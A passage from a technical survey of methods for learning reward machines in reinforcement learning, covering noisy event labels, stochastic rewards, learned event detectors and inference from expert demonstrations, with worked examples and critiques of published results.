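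The method merges identical samples into one example with a larger penalty, so the learned machine can fail to fit only rare traces. The penalties also give successes, dead ends and incomplete episodes equal total weight. Without this weighting, the first machines encoded only the rule to avoid decorations, because an agent acting at random breaks decorations far more often than it delivers coffee.

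The user has to choose how heavily to weigh explaining the examples against keeping the machine simple. In the coffee-and-mail task, total penalties of 100 or 200 for failing to explain examples produced machines too simple to solve the task reliably. Larger totals worked better, but results varied more between runs. The main experiments used a total of 3,200.

Finite penalties also rule out ISA's method of adding a state whenever no smaller automaton fits the examples. A small automaton would always be accepted, because it can leave examples unexplained, so the search would stop too early. Prob-IRM instead lets ILASP use up to ten states from the start.

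Correct but rare traces also look like noise. Once the agent has settled on one route, traces from other routes become a small part of the sample, and the learner may drop them. Prob-IRM therefore generates extra examples from the current machine by listing its paths to success and failure. This made learning much faster in a task with four coloured balls at a confidence of 0.8. It probably also makes some of the machine's mistakes harder to correct, since the generated examples treat the current machine as correct, although they have only a quarter of the weight of sampled ones.

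ISA's convergence proof does not carry over to this setting. Parac and colleagues give an example in which visiting either A or B completes the task. The penalties for unexplained traces total 10, and each edge in the machine adds 6 to the sum the learner minimises. Explaining both kinds of success requires a second edge, which adds 6, whereas ignoring the rarer kind adds at most 5. The learner therefore never prefers the correct machine and can alternate forever between one that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. The switches soon become very rare, and the hundredth comes only after hundreds of millions of new traces, but the learner has a wrong machine both before and after each switch.

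### Belief over machine states

With uncertain labels, the agent cannot know which state its machine is in. Prob-IRM keeps a belief b, which gives each machine state a probability. After each step, the new belief is

b′(u′) = Σ P(ℓ) · b(u), summed over all u and ℓ with δ(u, ℓ) = u′

P(ℓ) is the probability of the whole label, which is the product of the probabilities of the separate propositions. If the agent is almost certain that it is in start and receives the coffee report above, its belief becomes about 0.35 for start and 0.65 for carrying. The policy network receives this belief together with the environment state. The training reward equals the increase in the agent's believed probability of success minus the increase in its believed probability of failure.

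The update treats each step as a separate chance for the event to happen. If the agent bumps into a wall and stays on the same cell, two more identical reports raise its belief that it is carrying coffee from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. This increase is wrong if something about that cell causes the false alarm, because the repeated reports add no information and the belief should stay at 0.65. If the errors are independent, the update is too cautious, because a second report from the same cell should raise the probability of coffee to 0.995. Parac and colleagues found that this had little practical effect in their experiments, but an agent whose reward depends on its belief could in principle learn to stay where a detector misfires.

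The belief also replaces the counterexample test, since a single noisy trace cannot refute a machine. At the end of an episode, the agent learns for certain whether it succeeded, failed or did neither. The machine's error for that episode is the cross-entropy

−ln(probability that the belief gave to the actual outcome)

If the belief gave success a probability of 0.65 and the agent succeeded, the error is 0.43. Prob-IRM learns a new machine when the average error since the last attempt exceeds a threshold β = 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 55% for the actual outcome. It first waits for a minimum number of episodes, and it adopts the new machine only if ILASP gives it a better score. With these safeguards, varying β from 0 to 2 made little difference in the coffee-and-mail task. The 2024 paper stated the test backwards, with relearning when the error was *below* the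 threshold.

### Results in the office and the water world

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, which treats the detectors' output as correct, and with a recurrent policy that uses an LSTM as memory. The office tasks used five sets of ten random maps. In the water world, the agent steers a ball among twelve moving balls of six colours and must touch certain colours in a given order. In the main experiments, only the detector for the first event was noisy, except in the task that needs both coffee and mail, where both of those detectors were noisy.

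| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office | solved at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 | good at 1.0, much worse with noise | never reliable |
| Coffee and mail to office | solved at all levels | good at 1.0, even worse with noise | failed |
| Visit A, B, C and D | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | good at 1.0, did not converge with noise | failed |
| Red, green, blue | solved at all levels | good at 1.0, much worse with noise | much slower |
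| Red before green, blue at any time | solved at all levels | worse with noise | slower, but solved it |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | solved at all levels | failed even at 1.0 | no progress |

The comparison with ISA is good evidence that a learner has to allow for label noise, because ISA did well in most tasks until the noise appeared. The exception is the last row, where Parac and colleagues attribute ISA's failure to their training setup, which adds many conflicting examples at once and makes ILASP time out.

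The recurrent policy failed the office tasks even with perfect labels, so its results are less informative about the effect of noise. Its LSTM had only 32 units, and only the machine-based methods received extra rewards for progress. But on the coffee task, Prob-IRM eventually did about as well without those extra rewards, so they do not explain its advantage there.

With a sensor confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did somewhat worse with four and drastically worse with five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to an exponential fall in the number of clean successful traces as tasks get longer. If sampling keeps each visit with probability 0.8, about 51% of sampled successes include all three visits in a three-place task, and 33% include all five in a five-place task. That decline seems too gradual to fully explain the results. ILASP's search probably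 also contributes, since it took an average of 27% of the training time for four places at 0.8, and 75% in the worst run. At 0.9 the average was under 2%.

The search also gets harder when more of the detectors are noisy. In 2024, Parać and colleagues added noise to all three detectors that matter for the coffee task. Runs at a confidence of 0.5 did not finish within 24 hours, and the researchers put the practical limit at about 0.75. Even a detector that is right 99% of the time would fall below this limit for coffee.

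Parac and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, thresholding, which treats a proposition as true if its probability exceeds a fixed value. On the coffee task with a detector confidence of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, while a threshold of 0.9 rejected every report and the agent learned nothing. They take this as a reason to prefer beliefs, which need no threshold. But every report in this test had the same confidence, so a threshold could only accept them all or reject them all. A detector whose confidence varied between reports would test thresholding better. The success at 0.7 also suggests that, on an easy task, the weighted examples may matter more than the belief.

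### Independent detectors and known outcomes

Prob-IRM multiplies the probabilities of separate propositions, which assumes that detectors make their errors independently. Under this assumption, two detectors that each give false alarms on 1% of steps would both give one on the same step only once in 10,000 steps. If both use the same camera and glare causes all the errors, they fail together on one step in 100. The sampled traces would contain far too few of these joint errors, and the learner might mistake the real ones for a feature of the task. When trained classifiers replaced the simulated detectors in a test, the errors were more varied, and both Prob-IRM and an agent with a correct machine reached only suboptimal policies.

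The method also assumes that the agent always knows how an episode ended. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could judge this. The learner needs to know the outcome because it is the only reliable evidence for checking its labels. However, relying on the outcome makes the relearning test sensitive to the supervisor's mistakes. If the recorded outcome has a probability of 0.0001 under the belief, the error for that episode is 9.2. That one episode would keep the average error above 0.6 for 15 episodes, even if the machine predicted all the others perfectly. The experiments do not include wrongly recorded outcomes.

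### Learning the labels or fixing the machine

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* tries to correct the labels instead of tolerating their errors. Verginis and colleagues assume that each environment state has a fixed but uncertain label. After each visit to a state, the agent updates its estimate of the label using Bayes' rule. It then applies a threshold to its estimates and passes the resulting labels to JIRP, which treats them as correct.

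The agent keeps two estimates of the labelling function, one used to label the learner's traces and one updated with the latest evidence. When they differ significantly, it adopts the latest estimate and discards its machine, its value functions and all its stored traces. The agent then has to start learning again, but keeping traces labelled under the old estimate could force the learner into the kind of contradiction shown earlier.

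When the layout is fixed, this approach uses information that Prob-IRM ignores, since a cell that held a coffee machine in one episode still holds one in the next. Parać and colleagues point out that it doesn't work if the layout changes between episodes. The approach also needs repeated visits to the same state, which rarely happen in a continuous environment such as the water world.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses a narrower problem, in which the agent already has the correct machine and only has to track its state. According to Parac and colleagues, the paper compares thresholding, the belief update that Prob-IRM later adopted, recurrent policies that ignore labels, and a recurrent network that estimates the belief. The belief estimator can learn that repeated reports from one cell are not independent, but it needs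 correct labels during training, and an agent with correct labels could also use an ordinary reward machine learner.

### Stochastic reward machines

Reward noise requires a different change. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a miner who must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and take it to a market while avoiding traps. Gold pays 1 on average and platinum 1.1, but the amount varies with the ore's purity and the market price. An ordinary learner either finds no consistent machine or adds states to account for random differences in price.

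In a stochastic reward machine, each transition still leads to one next state, but it outputs a probability distribution over rewards. The agent draws a reward from this distribution when it runs QRM. Two machines with the same average reward at every step lead to the same optimal policy, so the learner only needs to get the average rewards right.

The user provides a noise bound ε, equal to half the width of the widest reward distribution. A machine is consistent with a trace if every observed reward lies within ε of the average that the machine predicts. Corazza and colleagues adapt the SAT formula from the section on exact learners. They replace its true-or-false reward variables with one real-valued variable m(p, ℓ) for the average reward on label ℓ in state p, and change the last rule to:

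If x(λ, p) is true, then |m(p, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε, for every prefix λℓ whose last reward in the sample is r.

The solver must now handle real numbers as well as logic. As before, the search starts with one state and adds states until a solution exists.

Suppose deliveries in the coffee task pay between 0.8 and 1.2, so ε = 0.2, and the agent has three traces:

c, o pays 0, 0.9

c, o pays 0, 1.1

o pays 0

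A one-state machine would need an average for o that is within 0.2 of 0, 0.9 and 1.1, which is impossible. The learner finds the usual two-state machine, where any average from 0.9 to 1.1 works for o in the carrying state.

The result depends heavily on the bound ε. If the user sets ε to 0.05, no average is close enough to both 0.9 and 1.1, and the search fails at every machine size. If ε is 0.6, an average of 0.55 is close enough to all three rewards. The learner then returns a one-state machine that gives a reward of 0.55 for any visit to the office.

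### Convergence and two case studies

The learning algorithm, SRMI, follows JIRP's loop with one extra step. When a reward lies too far from its predicted average, SRMI first tries to change the averages without changing the machine's states or transitions. It searches for a new machine only if this fails. It then sets each average to the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards observed for that transition. For asymmetric noise, the agent keeps a second set of estimates based on ordinary averages and uses those to learn its policy.

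Corazza and colleagues prove that SRMI converges in the limit to a machine with the correct average rewards, and therefore to an optimal policy. As with JIRP, the proof requires very long episodes and continued random exploration. The theorem is stated for all label sequences, but an agent can learn the correct averages from experience only for attainable ones.

The proof also assumes that any two reward distributions that fit inside one interval of width 2ε have the same average. Without this assumption, rewards spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 could be indistinguishable from rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, although their averages are 0.15 and 0.5. Corazza and colleagues expect most practical problems to meet this condition.

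That seems optimistic for tasks that sometimes fail by chance. Suppose a delivery gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The bound is ε = 0.5, and an average of 0.5 is consistent with every reward at the office, with or without coffee. SRMI would infer a one-state machine and never learn that coffee matters. Comparing frequencies, as the learners for regular decision processes do, would easily reveal the difference, but SRMI tests only the range of the rewards.

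Two case studies compared SRMI with JIRP and a baseline. The baseline repeats each surprising trajectory several times, averages the rewards and then applies JIRP's inference. Each method had ten runs. In the mining environment, the baseline repeated each trajectory 20 times. SRMI reached an optimal policy sooner than the baseline, while JIRP kept inferring larger machines until it ran out of time.

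The second environment was a farm, where the agent had to plant, water, harvest and sell in that order. The field changed at random between good, medium and bad states, and the average reward depended on its state at harvest. The label for each step was the entire environment step, so the agent rarely saw the same sequence twice. SRMI learned an optimal policy, while the baseline got stuck trying to collect five samples of one trajectory and JIRP timed out again. Without noise, all three methods did equally well in both environments.

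These results show that allowing for reward noise does little harm when there is none. However, both environments are small, and the user knew the noise bound in each. SRMI also needs correct labels. If the detector misses a coffee, the trace contains a reward for just visiting the office. A noise bound loose enough to allow for this error would be too loose to distinguish success from failure. Prob-IRM allows for wrong labels but assumes that outcomes are certain, so neither method handles a task with both kinds of noise.

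### Machines with random transitions

Dohmen and colleagues (2022) go further by adapting L* to learn probabilistic reward machines, whose transitions can also be random. Random transitions matter when a chance event has lasting consequences.

Suppose the coffee machine dispenses an empty cup one time in ten without the agent noticing, and only the first successful delivery earns a reward, so a second trip is useful only if the first delivery failed. Two trips produce the labels c, o, c, o in either case, so a stochastic reward machine must be in the same state whether or not the first delivery succeeded. Its expected reward for the second delivery can only be the overall average, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A probabilistic reward machine can move from start to carrying with probability 0.9 and stay in start otherwise. If the agent then receives no reward at the office, it can infer that the cup was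 empty and that another trip has a 90% chance of success.

Each query now needs many successful attempts, because the learner has to estimate how often each outcome follows a given label sequence. In the earlier example of ten unreliable moves, one attempt in 165 succeeds, so collecting 100 samples takes about 16,500 attempts.

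## Learning the events as well as the automaton

Even a detector that never makes mistakes is no help if it detects the wrong events. The learner of Toro Icarte and colleagues requires a finite set of detectors, as do most of the methods described so far. A few try to obtain the events from images or other raw observations instead.

### Missing and superfluous propositions

A reward machine's rewards depend only on the labels it reads. If two histories have the same sequence of labels but earn different rewards, no machine that reads only those labels can fit both, however many states it has.

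Suppose the office vocabulary has no proposition for coffee. The successful episode in the first section then has the labels {}, {}, {}, {}, {office}. If the agent steps onto an ordinary cell instead of the coffee machine, steps back and walks to the office, it produces the same labels but receives no reward.

False labels and random rewards also cause contradictions, as the previous section showed. A missing event is more likely to be the cause if the raw states explain why some episodes were rewarded and others weren't, for example if every rewarded episode crosses a certain cell and no unrewarded episode does. Hyde and Santos search raw environment steps for their triggers in this way.

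The contradiction may not appear immediately. If fetching coffee makes the walk four steps longer, the two label sequences contain different numbers of empty labels, and an exact learner can fit the rewards with a machine that counts steps. ISA's trace compression deletes the empty labels, so both episodes become {office} and the contradiction is obvious.

Each proposition added as a precaution doubles the number of possible labels. With "the radio is on" as a ninth proposition, the office has 512 possible labels instead of 256. If the radio can be on or off in any cell, the number of labels that actually occur rises from 9 to 18. The characteristic sample for the three-state office machine then grows from 54 traces to 108, and the number of four-label sequences from 6,561 to 104,976. A proposition for a fifth marked spot would also double the possible labels, but only one more label would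 occur, so the sample and the number of sequences would grow less.

An irrelevant proposition can also make a wrong machine fit. Suppose the radio happened to be on during the only successful delivery:

{coffee}, {office, radio} pays 0, 1

{office} pays 0

A one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for {office, radio} fits both traces and ignores the coffee. To refute it, the agent has to visit the office without coffee while the radio is on.

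### Objects on the screen as events

Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepSynth*, build the vocabulary from objects in an image. Their main example is the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player's character has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a rope, climb down another ladder and jump over a skull to reach a key. The key earns 100 points and opening a door earns another 300, but nothing before the key earns any. DeepSynth works as follows:

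1. An existing segmentation program divides the screen into objects, such as the character, the rope, the key, the doors and three ladders. The program does not need to name them.
2. The label for each step lists the objects whose pixels overlap the character's in any of the last four frames.
3. A SAT solver finds a smallest automaton that accepts the label sequences seen so far. To save time, it works on distinct pieces of three consecutive labels.
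4. The agent trains a separate Q-network for each automaton state. It gets a bonus for each label it has not yet seen in the current life.
5. When the agent discovers a new label, the solver extends the automaton. The agent keeps its existing networks and adds new ones.

The traces contain only sequences that the agent has produced, so a one-state automaton that accepts everything would fit them. DeepSynth therefore rejects any automaton that accepts a pair of consecutive labels the agent has never produced.

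This automaton records the order in which the agent reaches objects. It is not a reward machine, because the solver ignores the rewards. In the office, once the agent had produced every pair of labels, a one-state automaton would pass all the tests without recording whether the agent has coffee. The method suits games like Montezuma's Revenge better, because the layout largely determines the order in which the agent reaches objects.

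In that game, an ordinary deep Q-network and earlier methods that infer reward machines made no progress. The hierarchical method h-DQN found the door after 2 million steps, FeUdal after 100 million and an LSTM after 200 million. Hasanbeig and colleagues plot DeepSynth's progress as a curve and claim a hundredfold saving over existing approaches.

DeepSynth without the bonus made no progress either. The reward machine learners also lacked the bonus, so they probably failed more because of poor exploration than because of poor automata.

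Hasanbeig and colleagues also claim that, because the bonus is a form of reward shaping, it does not change which policies are optimal. But the theorem they cite applies only if the agent loses the extra reward when it leaves the state that gave it. Their agent keeps the bonus, so a detour to touch one more ladder can increase its total reward.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also tested DeepSynth on 22 smaller tasks, where it converged within 10 to 450 episodes. The deep Q-network timed out on ten of them, all with task automata of at least four states. However, the agent received the vocabulary (wood, grass, iron, gold and two work tables) in the seven Minecraft-like tasks, so these tasks did not test whether it could find events in images. Even for Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers assume that the segmentation works and do not report how accurate the labels were.

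### Training a classifier through the automaton

DeepSynth relies on a ready-made segmentation program, whereas *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) trains the event detector using only rewards. The agent is given the automaton but is not told what its events look like. For example, the automaton might require visits to a pickaxe, a door and some lava, none of which the agent can yet recognise.

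In place of sets of propositions, they use a list of symbols, exactly one of which applies at each step. A neural network looks at the environment state at step t and gives each symbol j a probability pⱼ. A vector q holds the probability of each machine state. The model then computes

qₜ = Σⱼ pⱼ · (qₜ₋₁ Tⱼ) and rₜ = qₜ R

Tⱼ is the automaton's transition table for symbol j, and R gives the reward for each machine state. This is essentially the belief update from the previous section, except that errors in the predicted rewards also train the classifier.

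Take the coffee task with the symbols coffee, office and nothing, and suppose that the episode ends on delivery. An untrained classifier might give these probabilities:

| Cell | coffee | office | nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee machine | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| office | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

After the agent visits the coffee machine, the model gives start and carrying a probability of 0.5 each. After it visits the office, the probability of delivered is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The agent receives the reward, so the cross-entropy error is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.2. Raising either the 0.5 or the 0.6 would reduce this error, so gradient descent raises both, which updates the classifier's predictions for two cells from a single reward at the end.

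A reward given only at the end of a longer task provides little information, so Umili and colleagues make the reward depend on the distance to the automaton's final state. For the three items above, the automaton has eight states but only four reward levels. The reward therefore shows how many items the agent has found, but not which ones.

Umili and colleagues tested eight tasks in a small grid world, once with the agent's coordinates as input and once with 64 by 64 pixel images. They ran each method five times per task, with 10,000 episodes in each run. The neural reward machine did almost as well as an agent with the correct labelling function, especially with coordinates, and an LSTM usually did much worse. They show returns only as curves and do not measure how often the classifier chose the right symbol.

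### Symbols that the rewards cannot distinguish

A high return does not show that the classifier has the right names for things. Suppose it mistakes the coffee machine for the mail and the mail for the coffee machine. Whether this matters depends on the task:

| Task | Rewards for visiting coffee, then mail | Predictions with the names swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and mail in either order | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
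| Coffee first, then mail | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

One successful episode reveals the swap if the task has a fixed order, but no episode can reveal it if the order is free. A classifier can also merge symbols. If either coffee or mail is enough to complete the task, the classifier can label both as coffee and still predict every reward.

Umili and colleagues call these errors reasoning shortcuts, and wrote an algorithm that finds every renaming of the symbols that leaves all rewards unchanged. With five symbols, a to e, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 renamings, including the correct one. Some of the counts were:

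| Task | Renamings that fit all rewards |
|---|---|
| a and b in either order | 54 |
| a, then b | 27 |
| a, b and c in any order | 24 |
| a, then b, and c at any time | 4 |
| a, then b, but never c or d | 4 |

In the first task, the classifier can swap a and b or leave them alone. It can also give each of the three irrelevant symbols any of their three names, which allows 3³ = 27 combinations. Fixing the order of a and b removes the swap and leaves those 27. In the last task, only c and d can be renamed, and each can have either name because both are equally forbidden.

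These counts assume that every sequence of symbols can occur. A real building may rule out some sequences and so allow more mistakes. If the agent always goes through the same doorway to reach the coffee machine and never turns back, the classifier can label the doorway as coffee.

These renamings do no harm while the task stays the same. But suppose an agent learned to fetch coffee and mail in either order, and swapped their names. If its next task were "coffee, then mail", it would fetch the mail first.

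Training one classifier on several tasks reduces the ambiguity, because a renaming has to fit all of them. The fourth task in the table leaves only d and e uncertain, so adding a task that forbids d but not e would determine every name. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses neural reward machines to train a classifier for tasks written as temporal logic formulas. Wrong names matter more there, because the agent has to follow formulas it has not seen before.

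### Learning the classifier and the automaton together

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) drops the assumption that the agent knows the automaton. The entries of T and R become trainable numbers, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. Dividing these numbers by a temperature τ below 1 pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the model behaves more like a deterministic machine. The agent periodically trains the classifier and both tables to predict the rewards in its recorded episodes. Its policy receives the environment state and the vector q.

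They repeated the eight grid-world tasks with five symbols and either 5 or 30 machine states. The model generally earned more reward than an LSTM, especially in tasks with forbidden items, where each violation brings an immediate penalty. The number of states made little difference. They again reported reward curves but no measure of symbol accuracy.

These results show that the model is useful as a memory, but not that it found the task's events or automaton. Dewidar and Umili do not compare a learned automaton with the true one, and their temperature of 0.5 does not force the tables to be deterministic. The model is a kind of recurrent network, and some of its advantage may come from training its memory to predict rewards.

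Learning the automaton as well makes the symbols' names completely arbitrary. If the classifier swaps any two symbols and the model swaps their transition tables, every prediction stays the same. With five symbols, every task therefore has at least 5! = 120 equally good namings. This does not affect the agent, but a person reading the machine would have to work out what "symbol 3" means.

The user still has to choose the number of symbols. Dewidar and Umili set it to the true number, five, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Too few symbols can bring back the problem of the missing proposition. The coffee task without decorations needs separate symbols for the coffee machine, the office and ordinary cells. If the coffee machine and the office share a symbol, two visits to the office look the same as a delivery.

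If episodes with identical symbols end in different rewards, an exact learner would report that no machine fits the data. A model trained by gradient descent always returns some machine, and the contradiction appears only as an error that stops falling. If half of these episodes end in a reward, the error on the last step averages at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The user might easily mistake this plateau for noise or insufficient training.

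### Vision-language models as event detectors

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can detect events without training on the task, and the events it detects have names. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) ask the model Gemma-4-31B about one proposition at a time, such as whether the drawer is open. Each question includes a description of the scene and two reference images, one where the proposition is true and one where it is false. Querying the model at every step of training would take too much computation, so they train a small image classifier on its answers.

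Parac, Ardon and colleagues do measure label accuracy. In an 8 by 8 grid of coloured shapes, the vision-language model was right 99.6% of the time and the small classifier almost always. A simulated robot scene was harder:

| Proposition | True in | Vision-language model | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer is unlocked | 51.8% of images | 98.3% correct | 98.9% |
| Window is unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
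| Drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 81.7% |
| Window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 58.3% |
| Cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

For the open window, the model was less accurate than always answering "no", which would have been right 63.9% of the time.

For policy learning, Parac, Ardon and colleagues used reward machines written by experts, and compared several ways of handling the labels. The success rates in the robot scene were:

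| Task | Labels taken as correct | Belief from labels alone | Belief with scene knowledge | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The second column of results uses a belief update like Prob-IRM's, which did not help here. The third column adds the detectors' error rates and facts such as that a locked drawer cannot open. With these, the agent did as well as with true labels on every task except the one that requires recognising a closed drawer and window. In the grid of shapes and a 3D collecting game, the labels were good enough that all four versions did about equally well.

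People still do much of the work. Someone describes the scene, including what a locked drawer looks like, and chooses the reference images. The error rates come from trajectories with true labels. A language model can suggest the propositions, and in every test its suggestions covered all those the tasks required, but the policy experiments used propositions written by experts.

All these methods therefore still depend on a choice of vocabulary, but they make it in different places. In DeepSynth, the vocabulary depends on the segmentation and on the decision to treat overlapping pixels as events. Neural reward machines take the symbols from a known automaton. The fully learnable version needs the least input, only the number of symbols, which is much easier to supply than a list of events with detectors. However, its symbols have no names and may not correspond to anything a person would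 recognise. With a vision-language model, the vocabulary depends on the prompts and on the concepts the model learned in pretraining.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues do not learn machines from traces, but their accuracy figures suggest how well such a detector would work with a method that does. In the grid of shapes, an error rate of 0.4% on each of five propositions gives a wrong label on about 2% of steps, if the errors are independent. An episode of average length, 47 steps, would contain an error about 61% of the time, so an exact learner would soon run into a contradiction. The small classifier removes almost all of these errors, probably because they are scattered and mostly cancel out in training. The errors about the window are systematic, and the small classifier learned them too.

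## Inferring the machine from expert behaviour

An observer watching an expert often sees neither rewards nor outcomes. In inverse reinforcement learning, the task is then to find a reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal. There are always many such functions. For example, a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal in the usual sense.

In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the current state and action, so the expert needs no memory. If the reward comes from a reward machine, the expert must also track the machine state u, so its policy has the form π(a | s, u). The observer sees s and a but not u. For example, the expert may head for the coffee machine from a corridor cell on one occasion and for the office from the same cell on another, and the observer has to infer what the expert remembers that explains the difference.

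### Different behaviour in the same place

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, turned this idea into an exact method. The observer knows the environment's transition probabilities and a labelling function that gives each environment state one label. The expert maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · ( rₜ + λ · H(π(· | sₜ, uₜ)) )

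H is the entropy of the expert's choice of action, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and λ > 0 sets how much the expert values this randomness. The optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, u, a)/λ), where Q is the long-run value of the action. The expert therefore takes better actions more often but sometimes takes each of the others. Each reward function now has exactly one optimal policy, although several reward functions can still share the same policy.

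Let σ be an attainable label sequence that can end in environment state s. The observer can describe the expert's behaviour without mentioning u, as a policy that depends on the label history:

π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ*(u₀, σ))

Here δ*(u₀, σ) is the machine state after reading σ. If two histories σ and σ′ lead to different action probabilities in the same environment state, they must lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example, but neither history has to be a failure, so "separating pair" is a clearer name.

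Take the coffee task again, with one paid delivery and no decorations, and leave out empty labels. In a cell between the coffee machine and the office, the expert might behave as follows:

| History | Most likely move |
|---|---|
| nothing yet, or o | towards the coffee machine |
| c, or c, c | towards the office |
| c, o | all directions equally likely |

Histories from different rows form separating pairs, so the machine needs at least three states. In the earlier sections, a learner that saw rewards discovered the finished state only after a second attempted delivery. The expert's aimless wandering after the first delivery reveals this state sooner, because the expert's behaviour depends on the rewards it still expects.

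### Solving for transitions, then rewards

The search resembles the SAT encoding for rewarded traces, but without variables for rewards. For each label k, a matrix Bₖ of true-or-false variables records which machine state leads to which. Every row must contain exactly one 1. If e₁ is the vector with a 1 for the initial state, then a history σ = k₁…kₘ leads to the state marked by the 1 in

v(σ) = Bₖₘᵀ ⋯ Bₖ₁ᵀ e₁

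For every separating pair, the formula requires that v(σ) and v(σ′) do not have a 1 in the same place. As before, the learner adds machine states until the solver finds a solution.

Under an optional rule, a label that leads into a state cannot also lead out of it. Repeating the label then has no effect, so the learner can drop many redundant pairs. Like trace compression in ISA, the rule excludes tasks where seeing the same label twice in a row matters.

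Once the transitions are known, the expert's policy over pairs (s, u) is known too. An existing inverse reinforcement learning method then searches for rewards that make this policy optimal, with one reward for each combination of machine state and label.

Histories of length |S| · u_max² are enough if the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u_max states. The proof runs the true and learned machines side by side and cuts out loops, like the argument that gave 972 steps for the office. Any longer separating pair that would refute the learned machine can be shortened in this way to fit the limit.

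The proof covers only the transitions, so the second step, which infers the rewards, can still fail. Suppose a building has two floors joined by stairs that only go up. Each visit to a mail cell earns a reward of 1 downstairs and −1 upstairs. The expert never visits the same cell before and after the stairs, so there are no separating pairs and the solver returns a one-state machine. That machine has a single reward for mail, which cannot explain why the expert seeks mail downstairs and avoids it upstairs. The reward step would fail, and the algorithm does not specify what to do next, though adding another state would be a natural response.

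### Machines that no optimal policy separates

The method aims to recover a machine up to *policy equivalence*. Two machines are policy-equivalent in a given labelled environment if their optimal policies choose actions with the same probabilities after every attainable history. Machines that give the same rewards on all attainable label sequences are policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines can give different rewards on some of those sequences.

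Suppose γ = 0.9 and compare two machines for the coffee task with decorations:

- The four-state machine gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and 1 for every later step, forever. After a breakage it gives nothing. Delivered and broken are separate states.
- The three-state machine gives a reward of 10 for a delivery and nothing afterwards. A delivery and a breakage both lead to a single finished state.

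A delivery is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in both cases. No action after that makes any difference, so the expert moves at random whether it has succeeded or failed. Its policy is the same under both machines after every history. A learner that minimises the number of states returns the three-state machine, which no longer records whether the task succeeded. Observed rewards would distinguish the two machines at the first delivery.

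Shehab and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a block-stacking task. A robot has to build configuration a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. It receives a reward of 1 at every step after it succeeds, but if it passes through d it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. With four machine states allowed, more than 1,000 sets of transitions fitted the expert's policy. With three, the solver found only one machine, apart from renamings of its states, and that machine merged the success and failure states into one.

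The other tests recovered the true machine, again apart from the names of its states. All used γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The sufficient lengths below follow from the formula:

| Task | Environment states | History length used | Sufficient length | Separating pairs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 6 | 256 | 7,264 | 0.8 s |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 9 | 144 | 241,435 | 2.9 s |
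| Stack a, b, then c | 60 | 9 | 540 | 31,656 | 0.6 s |

Histories much shorter than the theorem requires were therefore enough. The hallway required longer histories because its label comes between the rooms. Without the rule about repeated labels, the first task had 168,341 pairs. Solving took 7 seconds, and writing the formula took far longer.

In practice, the user can stop when all solutions differ only in how their states are named. This is safe only if the true machine has no more states than those solutions. Otherwise, a longer history could still reveal a difference that requires another state.

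### Estimating the policy from demonstrations

In these tests, the learner had the expert's exact action probabilities. The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results to a finite set of demonstrations. The learner estimates the probabilities by counting how often the expert takes each action in each environment state after each label history.

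As in AdaCT-H, a difference between two estimates should count only if it is large enough. By a standard bound on errors in estimated frequencies, about 1,850 visits to the same state after the same history are enough to keep the total error over the block-stacking task's nine actions below 0.1 with 95% probability, but few long histories occur that often.

The simulated demonstrations lasted 20 steps each. With an error level of 0.05, the results for the two stacking tasks were:

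| Demonstrations | Pairs, stack a, b, c | Solutions | Pairs, stack and avoid | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 | 130 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 | 1,680 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 | 4,771 | 4 |

Two solutions are the best possible result, because a three-state machine with a fixed initial state stays the same when its other two states swap names. In the first task, 5,000 demonstrations left four solutions, but ruling out the last wrong machine took up to a million. That machine differed from the true one only in the transition for rebuilding configuration a at a later stage.

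The solver treats every separating pair as certain, so a single false one could force an extra state. The true machine still fitted all 6,242 pairs in the largest sample, which suggests that the test rarely accepts a false difference. Because the test is this strict, it also misses many real differences.

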